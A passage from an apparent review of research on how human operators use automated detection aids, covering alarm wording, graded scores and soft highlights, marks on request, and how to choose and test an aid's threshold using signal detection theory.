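People may instead fall back on whatever answer requires the least action or commitment. In Du and colleagues' task, students answered "no threat" by doing nothing. In Patterson and Kunar's, the "absent" message may have made it easier to move on without a full search. Baker and Bindemann's results count against a strong form of this idea, because making "different" sound like just moving on had no effect. But their participants had to press a key for either answer, so neither took less effort. The experiment therefore rules out an effect of the label, but not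 of a real default in which an operator clears an image by doing nothing.

What people believe is at stake may matter more than the name of the verdict. Wiczorek and Meyer found more rechecking in the cancer version of their task than in the tissue version. Even in the tissue version, students rechecked "tissue B" verdicts more often than "tissue A" verdicts when both were equally accurate. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that the pictures kept the labels from seeming neutral. Only a "tissue A" picture contained the digit 3, so students may still have worried about missing something.

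Rice and McCarley's results favour a softer message for false alarms, while Patterson and Kunar's favour a definite one, at least for reducing misses. Feedback may explain the difference. Rice and McCarley's participants learned after every bag whether the aid had been wrong, so each explicit false alarm could reduce their trust in it. Patterson and Kunar's participants never found out, and may have kept trusting "Cancer Present" even though it was usually wrong. An airport screener who opens every flagged bag, and so soon learns which alarms were false, may therefore respond better to a neutral message, and a sonar operator who gets no reports back may respond better to a definite one. Nobody has tested either wording with trained operators and targets as rare as theirs.

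## Showing a score, a soft highlight or a cue on request

A yes-or-no flag marks an object that barely passed the threshold the same way as one that scored far above it. A graded display shows some of this difference, using a number, several levels of alarm or a highlight that grows stronger with the score. The operator can then decide how high a score must be to outweigh what they see in the image.

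### What a yes-or-no flag leaves out

If settings A and B of the running example are two thresholds on the same score, the more liberal setting B flags everything A flags plus some lower-scoring objects. The aid could then give a strong flag to objects scoring above A's threshold, a weak flag to those between the two thresholds and no flag to those below B's.

| In 100 images, half with a target | With a target | Without a target | Odds of a target |
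| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong flag | 39 | 6 | multiplied by 6.5 |
| Weak flag | 6 | 6 | unchanged |
| No flag | 5 | 38 | divided by 7.6 |

A weak flag is no evidence either way, because it is equally common on images with and without a target. At setting B, these 12 images look the same to the operator as the 45 with strong evidence, and at setting A they look the same as the 43 that are probably harmless. When 1% of images contain a target, setting B produces 2,466 flags. Of these, 1,266 are strong, and 6.2% of them are right. The other 1,200 are weak, and 1% of them are right, the same rate as for images picked at random.

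An ideal operator who sees all three messages uses three criteria: a lenient one after a strong flag, their usual unaided one after a weak flag, and a strict one after no flag. The table compares the results for an operator with a d' of 1.5, assuming the operator and the aid err independently.

| What the ideal operator sees | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags at setting A | 86% | 12% | 86.6% |
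| Flags at setting B | 88% | 15% | 86.8% |
| Flags at the best single threshold | 87% | 13% | 87.0% |
| Strong and weak flags | 88% | 12% | 87.9% |
| The full score | 89% | 11% | 89.2% |

With strong and weak flags, the operator gets B's hit rate with A's false-alarm rate and makes fewer errors than at any single threshold. But even the full score prevents only about two errors per 100 images compared with the best threshold, and an operator who misjudges the score could easily lose that gain. In Bartlett and McCarley's dot task, people did no better when the aid displayed the strength of its evidence.

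### A similarity score or a verdict

Mueller compared a score with a verdict in a face-matching task. Only 16 of the 160 pairs showed different people. Participants rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", first on their own and then with a face recognition system's output. Fifty-four participants saw a similarity score from 0 to 1 and knew that the system counted anything above 0.5 as a match. Another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system made no errors on these pairs.

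The score and the verdict raised d' by about the same amount. But the group that saw verdicts was more biased towards answering "match" and so missed more mismatches, which at a border would mean letting someone through on another person's passport. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs, and it affected even the first answer to each pair, which participants gave before seeing the verdict. Nine in ten verdicts were "match", so participants may have come to expect that answer.

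Mueller recommends showing users the score. However, a third group of 111 people judged the same pairs with no aid, and their lean towards "match" did not differ reliably from the verdict group's. The score may therefore have reduced a tendency people already had, rather than the verdict creating one. The score and verdict groups also took part in separate experiments, one after the other, so they may have differed in other ways.

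Participants who saw the score changed their answers most when it was far from 0.5 and much less when it was close, while those who saw only verdicts changed their answers about equally on all pairs. Being cautious about borderline scores brought no benefit because the system was right about those pairs too, which may be why the score did not raise d' more than the verdict did. Such caution makes sense if the system makes its errors on borderline pairs, so a better test would use a set of faces on which it made some errors.

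Carragher and Hancock had earlier added a similarity score to the aid's verdict and found no further benefit. Their participants could answer only "same" or "different", which Mueller suggests may have hidden smaller effects of the score.

### Alarms with several levels

A likelihood alarm replaces the score with a few levels, such as "Danger" and "Warning". *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In a cockpit task, people made more accurate decisions with a likelihood alarm than with a yes-or-no alarm, especially when they were busy. In a driving simulator, people drove better when the alarm was louder for more urgent dangers, partly because the yes-or-no alarm made them react too abruptly. Another study found a benefit only when the aid was prone to false alarms, and Wickens and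 Colcombe found no benefit.

Swanson suspected that the results depend on where designers place the boundaries between levels. Participants searched for one oddly shaped "cell" among others, either alone or with one of four aids that all had a d' of 2. The yes-or-no aid gave a verdict on every trial and was right 84% of the time. The three graded aids gave a verdict only when the score was high or low enough, and reported the other trials as uncertain. Their verdicts were right 90%, 94% and 96% of the time. Signal detection theory implies that aids this accurate would give verdicts on roughly 80%, 60% and 50% of trials, respectively.

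All four aids helped people find targets. The graded aids seemed to help slightly more than the yes-or-no aid, but this was only a trend. There may be a limit to how often an aid can usefully report that it is uncertain. Swanson cites a baggage experiment by McCarley in which people were more willing to use a graded aid than a yes-or-no one, but among graded aids they preferred one that gave verdicts more often.

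In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) tested likelihood alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint. Graduate students had 9 seconds to decide whether an X-ray image of a bag contained a forbidden item, and 30% of the images did. Each student judged 100 images with a yes-or-no alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a likelihood alarm that added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and only six students were tested at each level.

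With the yes-or-no alarm, students' d' rose with the aid's reliability, from about 1.8 to 2.4 and then 2.8. With the likelihood alarm, d' was highest with the 80% aid and fell to 1.87 with the 90% aid, well below the aid's own d' of 2.56. The two alarms differed statistically significantly only with the 90% aid. Zhou concludes that designers should match the type of alarm to the aid's reliability.

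It is hard to explain this result by the information in the messages. Students could have treated "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", and so had the same information as the yes-or-no alarm gave. With the 90% aid, only about 16 images in 100 had one of the two intermediate messages. Yet if students' criteria were roughly neutral, the fall in d' means about ten more errors per 100 images. With the 70% aid, about 64 images in 100 had an intermediate message, but the type of alarm made no reliable difference. Perhaps the extra levels made students doubt the 90% aid in general, but with six people, chance is at least as likely.

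Zhou also excluded one student for being less accurate than the aid, although one of the main questions in this kind of experiment is whether people are less accurate than the aid. Two more of the 21 students are missing from the analysis, and Zhou does not explain why.

### Showing pharmacists the AI's uncertainty

Pharmacists check that a filled bottle contains the prescribed drug. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 licensed pharmacists to do this from photographs, with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. In 100 trials with the AI, 24 bottles contained the wrong drug. The AI rejected 22 of these and 16 of the 76 correct bottles. Half the pharmacists also saw a plot of 50 estimates of the probability that the AI had identified the drug correctly. The plot was narrower when the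 estimates agreed more closely.

Pharmacists who saw the plot trusted the AI more at the end of the session, but this result is barely significant, and only because Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Average trust over the session was 77 out of 100 with the plot and 70 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Trust also changed more from trial to trial when pharmacists saw the plot. It fell further when the AI approved a wrong drug, perhaps because the plot had made the AI look certain. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists without the plot but fell among those with it. In 16 of these 22 cases, the plot was wide and had mixed colours, which some pharmacists took as a reason to doubt the AI.

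The trouble may be that the plot showed the AI's confidence in the drug's identity, while a pharmacist deciding whether to reject a bottle needs to know the AI's confidence that the bottle is wrong. An AI may be unable to tell which of two drugs is in a bottle but still be certain that neither is the one prescribed.

Kim and colleagues did not analyse accuracy or response times, so the study can't show whether the plot would prevent dispensing errors. One pharmacist reported slowing down when the plot turned red and yellow, which could be useful even if it lowered trust.

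### Soft highlights instead of boxes

A soft highlight shows the score in the image by making likely targets darker or more strongly coloured. The operator doesn't have to read a number, and a faint highlight can draw some attention to an object that would score too low for a box. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) tested the idea in seven online experiments.

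In the first experiment, 25 people had 15 seconds to click on ten handwritten 2s among 100 digits, with each digit shaded according to a simulated aid's score. Even a very weak aid, with a d' of 0.75, seemed to help. People took 10.7 seconds to find eight of the 2s, compared with 11.4 seconds without highlighting. Kneusel and Mozer warn that they tried several measures and not all showed a benefit. In a later experiment with similarly weak aids, 41 people found targets faster with graded shading than with just two shades, one for digits that scored above 0.5 and one for the rest. The difference was small to medium.

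In the last three experiments, people searched satellite photographs for a McDonald's restaurant with the help of a real neural network. The network either drew red boxes around places that scored above 0.5 or tinted the image red in proportion to the score. The table gives the results of the last two experiments, with 90 people in each. In the first of these, people learned at once whether each click was right and could keep trying. In the second, they gave one answer per image.

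| | No marks | Boxes | Soft highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restaurants found, several tries | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Time to give up when there was none, several tries | 9.4 s | 9.6 s | 11.3 s |
| Restaurants found, one answer | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| d', one answer | 2.07 | 2.45 | 2.60 |

People found more restaurants with soft highlights than with boxes in both experiments, but the difference in d' was only marginally significant (p = 0.057). When people gave one answer per image, boxes and soft highlights led to about the same number of false reports, and both led to more than no marks did. When people had several tries, soft highlights made them search longer before giving up. This may be a benefit if it means they quit less readily, but it takes time.

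Kneusel and Mozer tested boxes at only one threshold, 0.5. When people had several tries, soft highlights helped them find restaurants that scored below 0.5 and so had no box. A lower threshold would have put boxes around some of these. But soft highlights also worked better than boxes for restaurants that had a box, so the threshold probably doesn't explain all of their advantage.

### Glows and threat bars for soldiers

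The US Army has tested similar displays in virtual reality. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) reports an experiment in which 40 soldiers watched a figure walk towards them and decided from its camouflage pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The figure had a yellow box around it, a soft yellow glow or no mark. In both conditions with marks, the aid also wrongly marked about a third of the civilians in the street.

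The kind of mark did not affect how often soldiers misidentified the figure or how quickly they first looked at it. Neither mark reliably made them miss more civilians in the windows overall. Soldiers rated the glow more frustrating than no mark (45 versus 36 out of 100), and several reported eye discomfort, perhaps because the glow seemed to flicker. The glow was equally strong whatever the aid's confidence, so the experiment tested only the appearance of a soft highlight and does not show whether graded information would help.

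*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) added that information to the same task. Above the box, soldiers saw either a bar or a row of ten dots that filled according to the estimated chance that the figure was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. The researchers expected the displays to reduce errors, but the data from 29 soldiers gave little evidence that they did.

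The displays did seem to change soldiers' criterion when a clearly patterned figure first appeared far away. With the box alone, 18% of "enemy" answers were wrong, against 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. The share of "friendly" answers that were wrong hardly changed. Since half the figures were enemies, these rates imply that soldiers answered "enemy" about a quarter of the time with the box alone and nearly half the time with the other displays.

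Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the display when the figure was hard to see. That trust may be reasonable, because soldiers saw poorly at that distance, but the display was also least accurate there. If the effect is real, more friendly soldiers would have come under fire. The evidence is limited, because the researchers did not report a direct test of whether "enemy" answers became less accurate.

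### Marks on request

An aid can also hide its marks until the operator asks for them. In Kunar's first experiment, people without medical training searched breast X-rays for simulated cancers, which were present in 10% of the images. In one session, the aid's boxes appeared with the image. In the other, participants answered first and could then ask to see the image again with any box the aid had drawn.

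| | Boxes shown automatically | Boxes on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% |

If these rates applied to 1,000 images with 100 cancers, showing boxes only on request would cause 6 more missed cancers and 117 fewer false alarms. This resembles the effect of raising the aid's threshold, and overall d' did not differ reliably. (Kunar's calculated c points towards a more liberal criterion with boxes on request, which is hard to reconcile with these error rates.)

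Participants asked for the aid's help on only 34% of images, and they did not ask reliably more often when there was a cancer. When they did ask, they missed about as many cancers as they did with automatic boxes and accepted more of the false boxes. The drop in false alarms therefore seems to come mostly from images where they never saw a box. Some participants also seem to have been rushing, since Kunar had to discard 14% of the answers for being too fast or too slow.

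The benefit of always showing the aid's boxes after participants had searched on their own came from the second experiment. Participants missed 21% of cancers this way, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared at the start. Their second answer took only about half a second on average, so they probably did not search the image again. Most of the improvement came from images where the box was in the wrong place. Participants did not have to point to the cancer, so someone who mistook the boxed area for a cancer would still have scored a hit. When the box was in the right place, showing it after the search led to more missed cancers than showing it at the start (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because participants were reluctant to change their first answer.

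Kunar cites earlier work by Hupse and colleagues in which readers did better with marks on request than with automatic ones. Cancers were much more common in that study. According to Kneusel and Mozer, readers could also ask for the aid's score for an area they had already noticed, which may be more useful than a box because it helps them decide whether the area is suspicious.

### When a graded display fails to help

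One possible reason is a poorly calibrated score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the objects that score 0.8 are targets. A score can rank objects well without being well calibrated. Mueller's similarity scores, for instance, were not probabilities, so a score of 0.5 did not mean that a match was as likely as a mismatch. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a score of 0.8 is correct when half the images contain a target, the same evidence implies only about a 4% chance of a target when 1% of images contain one. An operator who took 0.8 literally would then accept far too many false alarms.

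The evidence that poor calibration harms users is indirect. In one of Kneusel and Mozer's experiments, people seemed to find fewer targets with random highlights than with none, but random highlights are useless as well as badly calibrated. The pharmacists' loss of trust after the aid's confident mistakes also fits the idea that poor calibration does harm. None of these experiments compared two aids that ranked objects equally well but differed in calibration.

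Time pressure might also stop people from using a score, because a number or a row of dots takes time to read, but the evidence for this is weak. Gardony and colleagues sped up their task until soldiers answered in about 3 seconds. They found no overall gain from the threat displays, but didn't test the same displays at a slower pace. When the aid was 90% reliable, Zhou's students tended to take longer to report a forbidden item with the likelihood alarm, though this could be due to chance. In the cockpit experiment in Swanson's review, by contrast, graded alarms helped most when people were busy. A soft highlight may suit hurried users better than a number because they don't have to read it.

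Users may turn the score back into a yes or no by choosing their own cutoff. Mueller's participants did not do this entirely, because their confidence followed the score even among scores on the same side of 0.5. People in Bartlett and McCarley's dot task may have used a cutoff or just ignored the score.

If operators do use their own cutoffs, a graded display means that each operator, rather than the engineers, chooses the threshold. In the running example, an operator who ignored every weak flag would in effect be working at setting A, while one who treated weak and strong flags alike would be working at setting B. An agency could check for personal cutoffs by recording how often each operator accepts objects at each score. A sudden jump in acceptance at one score would suggest a cutoff, whereas a gradual rise would suggest that the operator was weighing the score against the image.

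## How to set the threshold for human use

When a person makes the decision, an agency needs to compare thresholds by what the operator and the aid find together. Signal detection theory gives a formula for choosing the best threshold from the aid's own hits and false alarms, and that formula is correct when the aid makes the decision itself.

### The best threshold for an aid acting alone

The formula combines the prevalence p with the value V of each of the four outcomes (CR is a correct rejection and FA a false alarm):

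β* = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(V(CR) − V(FA)) ÷ (V(hit) − V(miss))]

β* is the lowest likelihood ratio at which the aid should flag an object. Like the operator's β in the contingent cutoff model, it rises when targets are rarer and falls when misses cost more. Meyer and Kuchar point out that β* is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold. Lowering a very strict threshold adds many hits for each false alarm, but the curve flattens, and beyond the best point another hit is no longer worth the false alarms that come with it.

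At a prevalence of 1%, (1 − p) ÷ p is 99. If a miss were as bad as a false alarm, β* would be 99, and an aid with a d' of 2 would flag only about 10 of 100 targets, along with about 5 of 9,900 harmless images. If a miss were 99 times as bad, β* would be 1, which lies between the two settings of the running example. For the aid alone, the more conservative setting, A, is best when a miss is about 67 times as bad as a false alarm, and the more liberal setting, B, is best when it is about 175 times as bad.

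Moving from setting A to setting B finds 12 more targets and adds 1,188 false alarms, or 99 for each extra target. If the aid makes the decisions and these are the only two settings, B is the better choice when missing a target is worse than 99 false alarms.

### Why advice to a person is different

The formula counts every flagged target as found and every unflagged one as lost, but an operator may reject a true alarm or find a target that the aid missed. A false alarm may also take only a few seconds to check.

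Suppose an operator accepts 90% of true alarms and finds half of the unflagged targets. Flagging one more target raises its chance of being found from 50% to 90%, so the flag adds only 0.4 found targets on average. If the same operator accepts 10% of false alarms and wrongly reports 1% of unflagged harmless images, each extra false alarm adds 0.09 false reports on average, plus the time spent looking.

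These corrections move β* in opposite directions. If looking carried no penalty, β* would fall to less than a quarter of its original value (0.09 ÷ 0.4), and the aid should be more liberal than the formula implies. If the penalty for each look were about a third of the penalty for a false report, the corrections would cancel out. If it were larger, the aid should be more conservative.

An agency can't simply put the corrected values into the formula, because the operator's rates may change with the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar describe the threshold and the operator's criteria as coupled, meaning that the best setting for each depends on the other. A computer can find the best combination for an ideal operator, but someone has to measure what real operators do.

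*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives the example of a smoke alarm designed to detect the smallest amount of smoke. It might go off so often that people ignore it, and they could then miss more fires than they would with a less sensitive alarm.

### Counting what the operator and the aid find

The number of targets found is:

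(targets flagged × share of true alarms accepted) + (targets not flagged × share the operator finds)

With setting A, the operator described above finds 90% of the 78 targets the aid flags and half of the other 22, or about 81 in total. With B, the operator finds 90% of 90 and half of the other 10, or 86. The aid flags 12 more targets with B, but the team finds only about 5 more. That means nearly 250 extra false alarms for each extra target the team finds, compared with 99 for each extra target the aid flags.

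The table shows what happens if the operator behaves differently under B. All the rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

| Assumed operator | Targets found with A | Targets found with B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts 90% of true alarms, finds half the unflagged targets | 81 | 86 |
| Accepts only 85% of true alarms under B | 81 | 82 |
| Accepts only 80% of true alarms under B | 81 | 77 |
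| Finds only 30% of unflagged targets under B | 81 | 84 |
| Accepts only 85% and finds only 30% under B | 81 | 80 |
| Accepts 90% and never searches unflagged images | 70 | 81 |

If B's false alarms make operators accept fewer than about 85% of true alarms, B loses its advantage. A fall of 5 points is plausible because Moher and colleagues found a difference of that size between their two groups with circles, although that difference could be due to chance.

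Searching unflagged images less carefully does less harm, because B leaves only 10 targets unflagged. Even an operator who found none of them would find 81 targets in all, about as many as with A. But modest declines in both acceptance and searching can cancel B's benefit. If the operator accepted 87% of flagged targets and found only 30% of unflagged ones, the two settings would yield about the same number of targets.

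At the rates assumed earlier, an operator would also wrongly report more harmless images with B (about 313) than with A (about 206). That is about 22 more false reports for each extra target found. The extra reports might be acceptable if each one needs only a quick second look, but not if a diver has to check each one on the seabed.

### A procedure for choosing and testing a threshold

An agency could choose a threshold as follows:

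1. Decide how many false reports and how much inspection time one more found target is worth, and how many flags the operators can check.
2. Estimate how common targets are in the field.
3. Pick a few candidate thresholds from the aid's ROC curve, and add the option of working without the aid.
4. Test each option with the people who will do the job, at a realistic prevalence.
5. Count the targets that the operator and the aid miss together, and the harmless objects they report.
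6. Test each threshold with the display that operators will use.
7. Repeat the test when the prevalence or the model changes.

The test should include operators working without the aid, because an aid can make decisions worse. Meyer and Kuchar advise designers to think carefully before adding an aid that doesn't improve detection or offer another clear benefit, such as a lower workload.

### Workload and prevalence

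The number of flags that operators can check may rule out a liberal threshold. Suppose they have time for 2,000 flags in every 10,000 images and never search the unflagged images. With setting A, they can check all 1,266 flags and find 70 targets at 90% acceptance. Setting B produces 2,466 flags, so if they check flags in the order they arrive, they never reach 466 of them and find only about 66 targets.

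The result changes if operators review the highest-scoring flags first. If A and B are thresholds on the same score, operators then find about 77 targets with B, because the flags they don't reach are the lowest-scoring ones. An agency with too few operators to review every flag may therefore gain more from sorting the flags than from raising the threshold.

A mistake about prevalence greatly affects the choice of threshold. If targets were present in 0.1% of images instead of 1%, moving from A to B would add 999 false alarms for each extra target the aid flagged. Field records may underestimate prevalence because they count only the targets that someone found. If a test shows that the team finds 81% of targets, dividing the recorded number by 0.81 gives a better estimate.

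When targets are rare, raising the threshold may not make alarms trustworthy. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. In the running example, an aid with a d' of 2 would have to miss about 82 of 100 targets for half its alarms to be correct.

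Getty and colleagues had people do a tracking task and respond to warnings, with bonuses and penalties that rewarded accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times formed two clusters, one fast and one slow. Lowering a threshold may therefore increase the share of slow responses rather than gradually slow all of them. An agency that tests only two widely spaced thresholds could miss the point where most responses become slow.

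According to Getty and colleagues, the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the rewards offered. Their slow responses were therefore mostly a sensible way to protect the tracking task, and telling them to respond faster would have worsened their tracking. At 1% prevalence, settings A and B both have such a low PPV that operators may respond slowly with either.

### Testing with real users

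The threshold that will suit a particular group of operators is hard to predict without a test. Gadala and colleagues describe plausible arguments in both directions for drivers' collision alarms. Novices miss more hazards than experts, so they may need a more liberal alarm. But they may also brake sharply at false alarms that experts would ignore, which favours a more conservative one.

They ran such a test with 47 people and a simulated spell checker. Each person corrected four passages of about 650 words, two easy and two difficult, within a time limit. The spell checker used a liberal threshold for one passage of each kind and a conservative threshold for the other. Both versions made 9 errors on an easy passage: the liberal one marked all 13 misspellings but also 9 correct words, while the conservative one missed 6 misspellings and marked 3 correct words.

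On average, the threshold made little difference. People left 6.8 errors in an easy passage with the liberal checker and 7.5 with the conservative one, and about 12 in a difficult passage with either. But the effect varied with the editor's skill and the passage's difficulty. On easy passages, the better editors made 30% fewer errors with the liberal checker, while the weaker editors did better with the conservative one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the liberal checker, and the threshold hardly affected the better ones.

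The evidence that the best threshold depends on ability alone is weak. Only one of eight tests was significant (p = 0.04), which could easily happen by chance. That test also measured ability by the errors people made in the same four passages. When ability was measured with a separate dictation test, the result was not significant. There is stronger evidence that ability and difficulty together affect the best threshold, with three of four tests significant. An agency should therefore test both strong and weak operators, on images as difficult as those they will see at work.

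Such a test has to be large. An agency would need about 860 targets at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between operators finding 81% and 86% of targets, if all the judgements were independent. If 1% of images contain a target, that means 86,000 images per setting, or about 240 hours of work at 10 seconds an image. Forty operators could each do six hours of this. Showing the same operators the same images at both settings should reduce the number of images needed, provided they don't remember them.

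Adding more targets to the test set would make the test much cheaper, but operators usually report targets more readily when targets are common. As a compromise, an agency could use a set with more targets to rule out clearly poor thresholds, then test the best two at field prevalence. It could also slip a few known targets into ordinary work to keep a running estimate of how many targets the team misses, as long as the added targets stay rare.

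The same test should include the display, because the best threshold for boxes may not be the best one for soft highlights. Operators may accept flags less readily when the wording is different, and a graded display lets them choose their own cutoffs.

Retesting after a model change is a precaution based on how thresholds work, not on an experiment with operators. A new model may score the same objects differently, so keeping the old threshold can change both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Engineers can adjust the threshold to restore one of these rates, but the new model may still make errors that operators find easier or harder to catch. Operators may also keep treating flags as they did with the old model. Between tests, an agency can watch for sudden changes in how many images the aid flags and how many flags operators accept. Neither check requires knowing which flags were right.

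### Should users set the threshold themselves?

Some aids let users adjust the threshold. Gadala and colleagues mention a breast-cancer aid with nine combinations of settings, and say manufacturers often sell adjustable aids without guidance on how to set them. Adjustment can help when conditions vary. In a children's intensive care unit, for example, normal heart rate depends on age, so using the same alarm limits for every patient would cause too many alarms for some.

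Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, tested whether people can choose a good threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students decided whether to make or reject products, guided only by a red or green signal. Before each batch, they learned what share of products were faulty (15% or 85%) and the penalty for each type of error. In some batches they lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, and in others the penalties were reversed. Students set the signal's threshold with a slider and could change it after every ten products.

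One group of students saw the predictive values of each threshold as they moved the slider, another saw its hit and false-alarm rates, and a third saw neither. Students who saw predictive values lost the fewest points, an average of 8.7 per product, compared with 9.9 for those who saw hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for those who saw neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant.

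Students given predictive values adjusted the threshold almost as much as they should have when faults became more or less common. But all three groups gave too little weight to costs. When the costs were reversed, the best threshold moved by 1.7 on the slider's logarithmic scale, but students moved theirs by less than 0.5. The group given predictive values came closest to a rule that maximizes the share of correct verdicts and ignores costs. If 1% of images contain a target, an aid with a d' of 2 set by that rule would fail to flag about 90 of every 100 targets.

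These students had an easier problem than a real operator does. Their only evidence was the signal, so the formula for an aid acting alone gave the right answer. A sonar operator also looks at the image, and would have to predict how a new threshold would change their own decisions.

Botzer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lehto and others in which some people adjusted their own thresholds. They did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, although about 30% of their adjustments were in the wrong direction.

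People may not be able to tell afterwards which threshold helped them more. In the spell-checking experiment, 35 people had a preference between the two checkers, but they were not reliably more likely to prefer the one they had made fewer errors with. Good spellers chose no better than poor ones, and people did not choose better when the difference in their errors between the two checkers was larger.

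Meyer and Sheridan argue in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that control over the threshold helps users only if they have the relevant information and the ability to use it. An agency could provide both by letting operators choose among a few tested settings, each labelled with its predictive values and the number of targets that teams missed with it. The label should also include guidance on when to use the setting, since operators are likely to give too little weight to the consequences of errors.

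### Referring cases according to workload

A fixed threshold sends operators more flags on busy days. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) describes a system that instead adjusts how many cases people receive to how well they perform at each workload. The automation decides most cases and refers the rest to a person, who doesn't see its verdict. The system is therefore not an aid in the usual sense, but its method could also be used to choose which flags an operator checks.

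The algorithm calculates the benefit of referring each case to a person by subtracting the expected loss if the person handles it from the expected loss if the automation decides. This benefit depends on how many other cases the person has. For every possible workload, the algorithm therefore selects the cases with the largest benefits and adds those benefits up. It then uses the workload with the largest total.

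The cases worth referring to the operator are usually the uncertain ones. In the experiment, the penalty was 12 points for a miss and 8 for a false alarm. Referring an object was therefore most beneficial when it had a 40% chance of being hostile, because either answer from the automation then had the same expected penalty of 4.8 points.

To measure the effect of workload, Kaza and colleagues gave 28 people batches of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen, with two minutes for each batch. People followed a decision tree that, if used correctly, identified 87% of hostile objects and wrongly labelled 4.6% of the others as hostile. The computer guessed any object they didn't reach. The results roughly matched a simple model in which each object takes 12 seconds, so a person can finish ten and the computer guesses the rest.

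The analysis left out ten people who classified fewer than 55% of the objects. They probably coped worst with the workload, so the remaining data may understate how much a heavy workload harms performance.

In a second experiment, 14 people received some of the objects from batches of 30. In half the rounds, the algorithm chose which objects they received and how many, rarely more than nine. In the other half, they received seven objects chosen at random. Costs were reliably lower when the algorithm chose.

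Random selection is a weak comparison, though. In Kaza and colleagues' simulations, always referring the same number of the most useful cases did almost as well as varying the number. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right cases. An agency could get much of that benefit by sorting flags and limiting how many each operator checks in an hour, without measuring performance at every workload. But neither method would help with targets that the aid confidently scores as harmless, because the aid would never refer them.

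### How much the person still decides

The threshold also affects how much the final outcome depends on the operator. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure this and applies it to autonomous weapons, which governments have promised to keep under human control. The measure uses entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome. A yes-or-no decision has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain.

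human share = entropy of the final decision once the aid's verdict is known ÷ entropy of the final decision without that knowledge

The human share is 0% if the operator always copies the aid, because the aid's verdict then determines the decision. The share is 100% if the operator ignores the aid, because knowing the verdict then does not reduce uncertainty about the decision.

When half the images contain targets, the share for the ideal operator with a d' of 1.5 is about 45% at setting A and 44% at B. When only 1% of images contain targets and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is about 63% at A and 55% at B. The share is lower at B mainly because the operator reports a target in only 2% of unflagged images, compared with 5% at A.

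The threshold has a larger effect when the aid and the operator weigh errors differently. For an aid three times as sensitive as the operator, Douer and Meyer calculated a human share of less than 10% when the two weighed errors similarly, and 40–50% when the likelihood ratios they required differed by more than a factor of ten. A rational operator gives less weight to an accurate aid if, for example, it flags objects on evidence the operator considers far too weak to act on. When the aid was only a third as sensitive as the operator, the share was very high whatever the threshold.

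A larger human share isn't necessarily better, since an operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would have a share of 100%. An agency shouldn't choose a poor threshold to give the operator more influence, but it can use the measure to check whether the officially responsible person has any real effect on the outcome. The calculations assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the aid is. Real operators who give a good aid too little weight will have a larger share than calculated, and those who copy it will have a smaller one.

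### The case for and against a liberal default

Designers usually choose a low threshold because a missed target is much worse than a false alarm. This makes most sense when nobody searches the unflagged images, since every target the aid misses is then lost. Human reviewers also catch a smaller share of the remaining false alarms when the threshold is strict. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, which compared two aids, student pilots did better with the one that had the lower threshold, and this supports setting it low.

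Results from that aid are a poor guide to searches for rare targets. Half the aircraft in its test were on a conflict course, which Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge is far more than pilots would meet in real airspace. Most of its alarms were true. When only 1% of images contain a target, fewer than 4% of setting B's alarms are true, so the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger in such a search. Wickens and Colcombe also cite Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person may do better with an aid than alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

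A liberal default is therefore easiest to justify when operators can reject a false alarm quickly and have time to check every flag. It helps much less when operators search every image carefully anyway. If they accepted 90% of true alarms and found 80% of unflagged targets, they would find about 88 targets with A and 89 with B, which raises 1,188 more false alarms.
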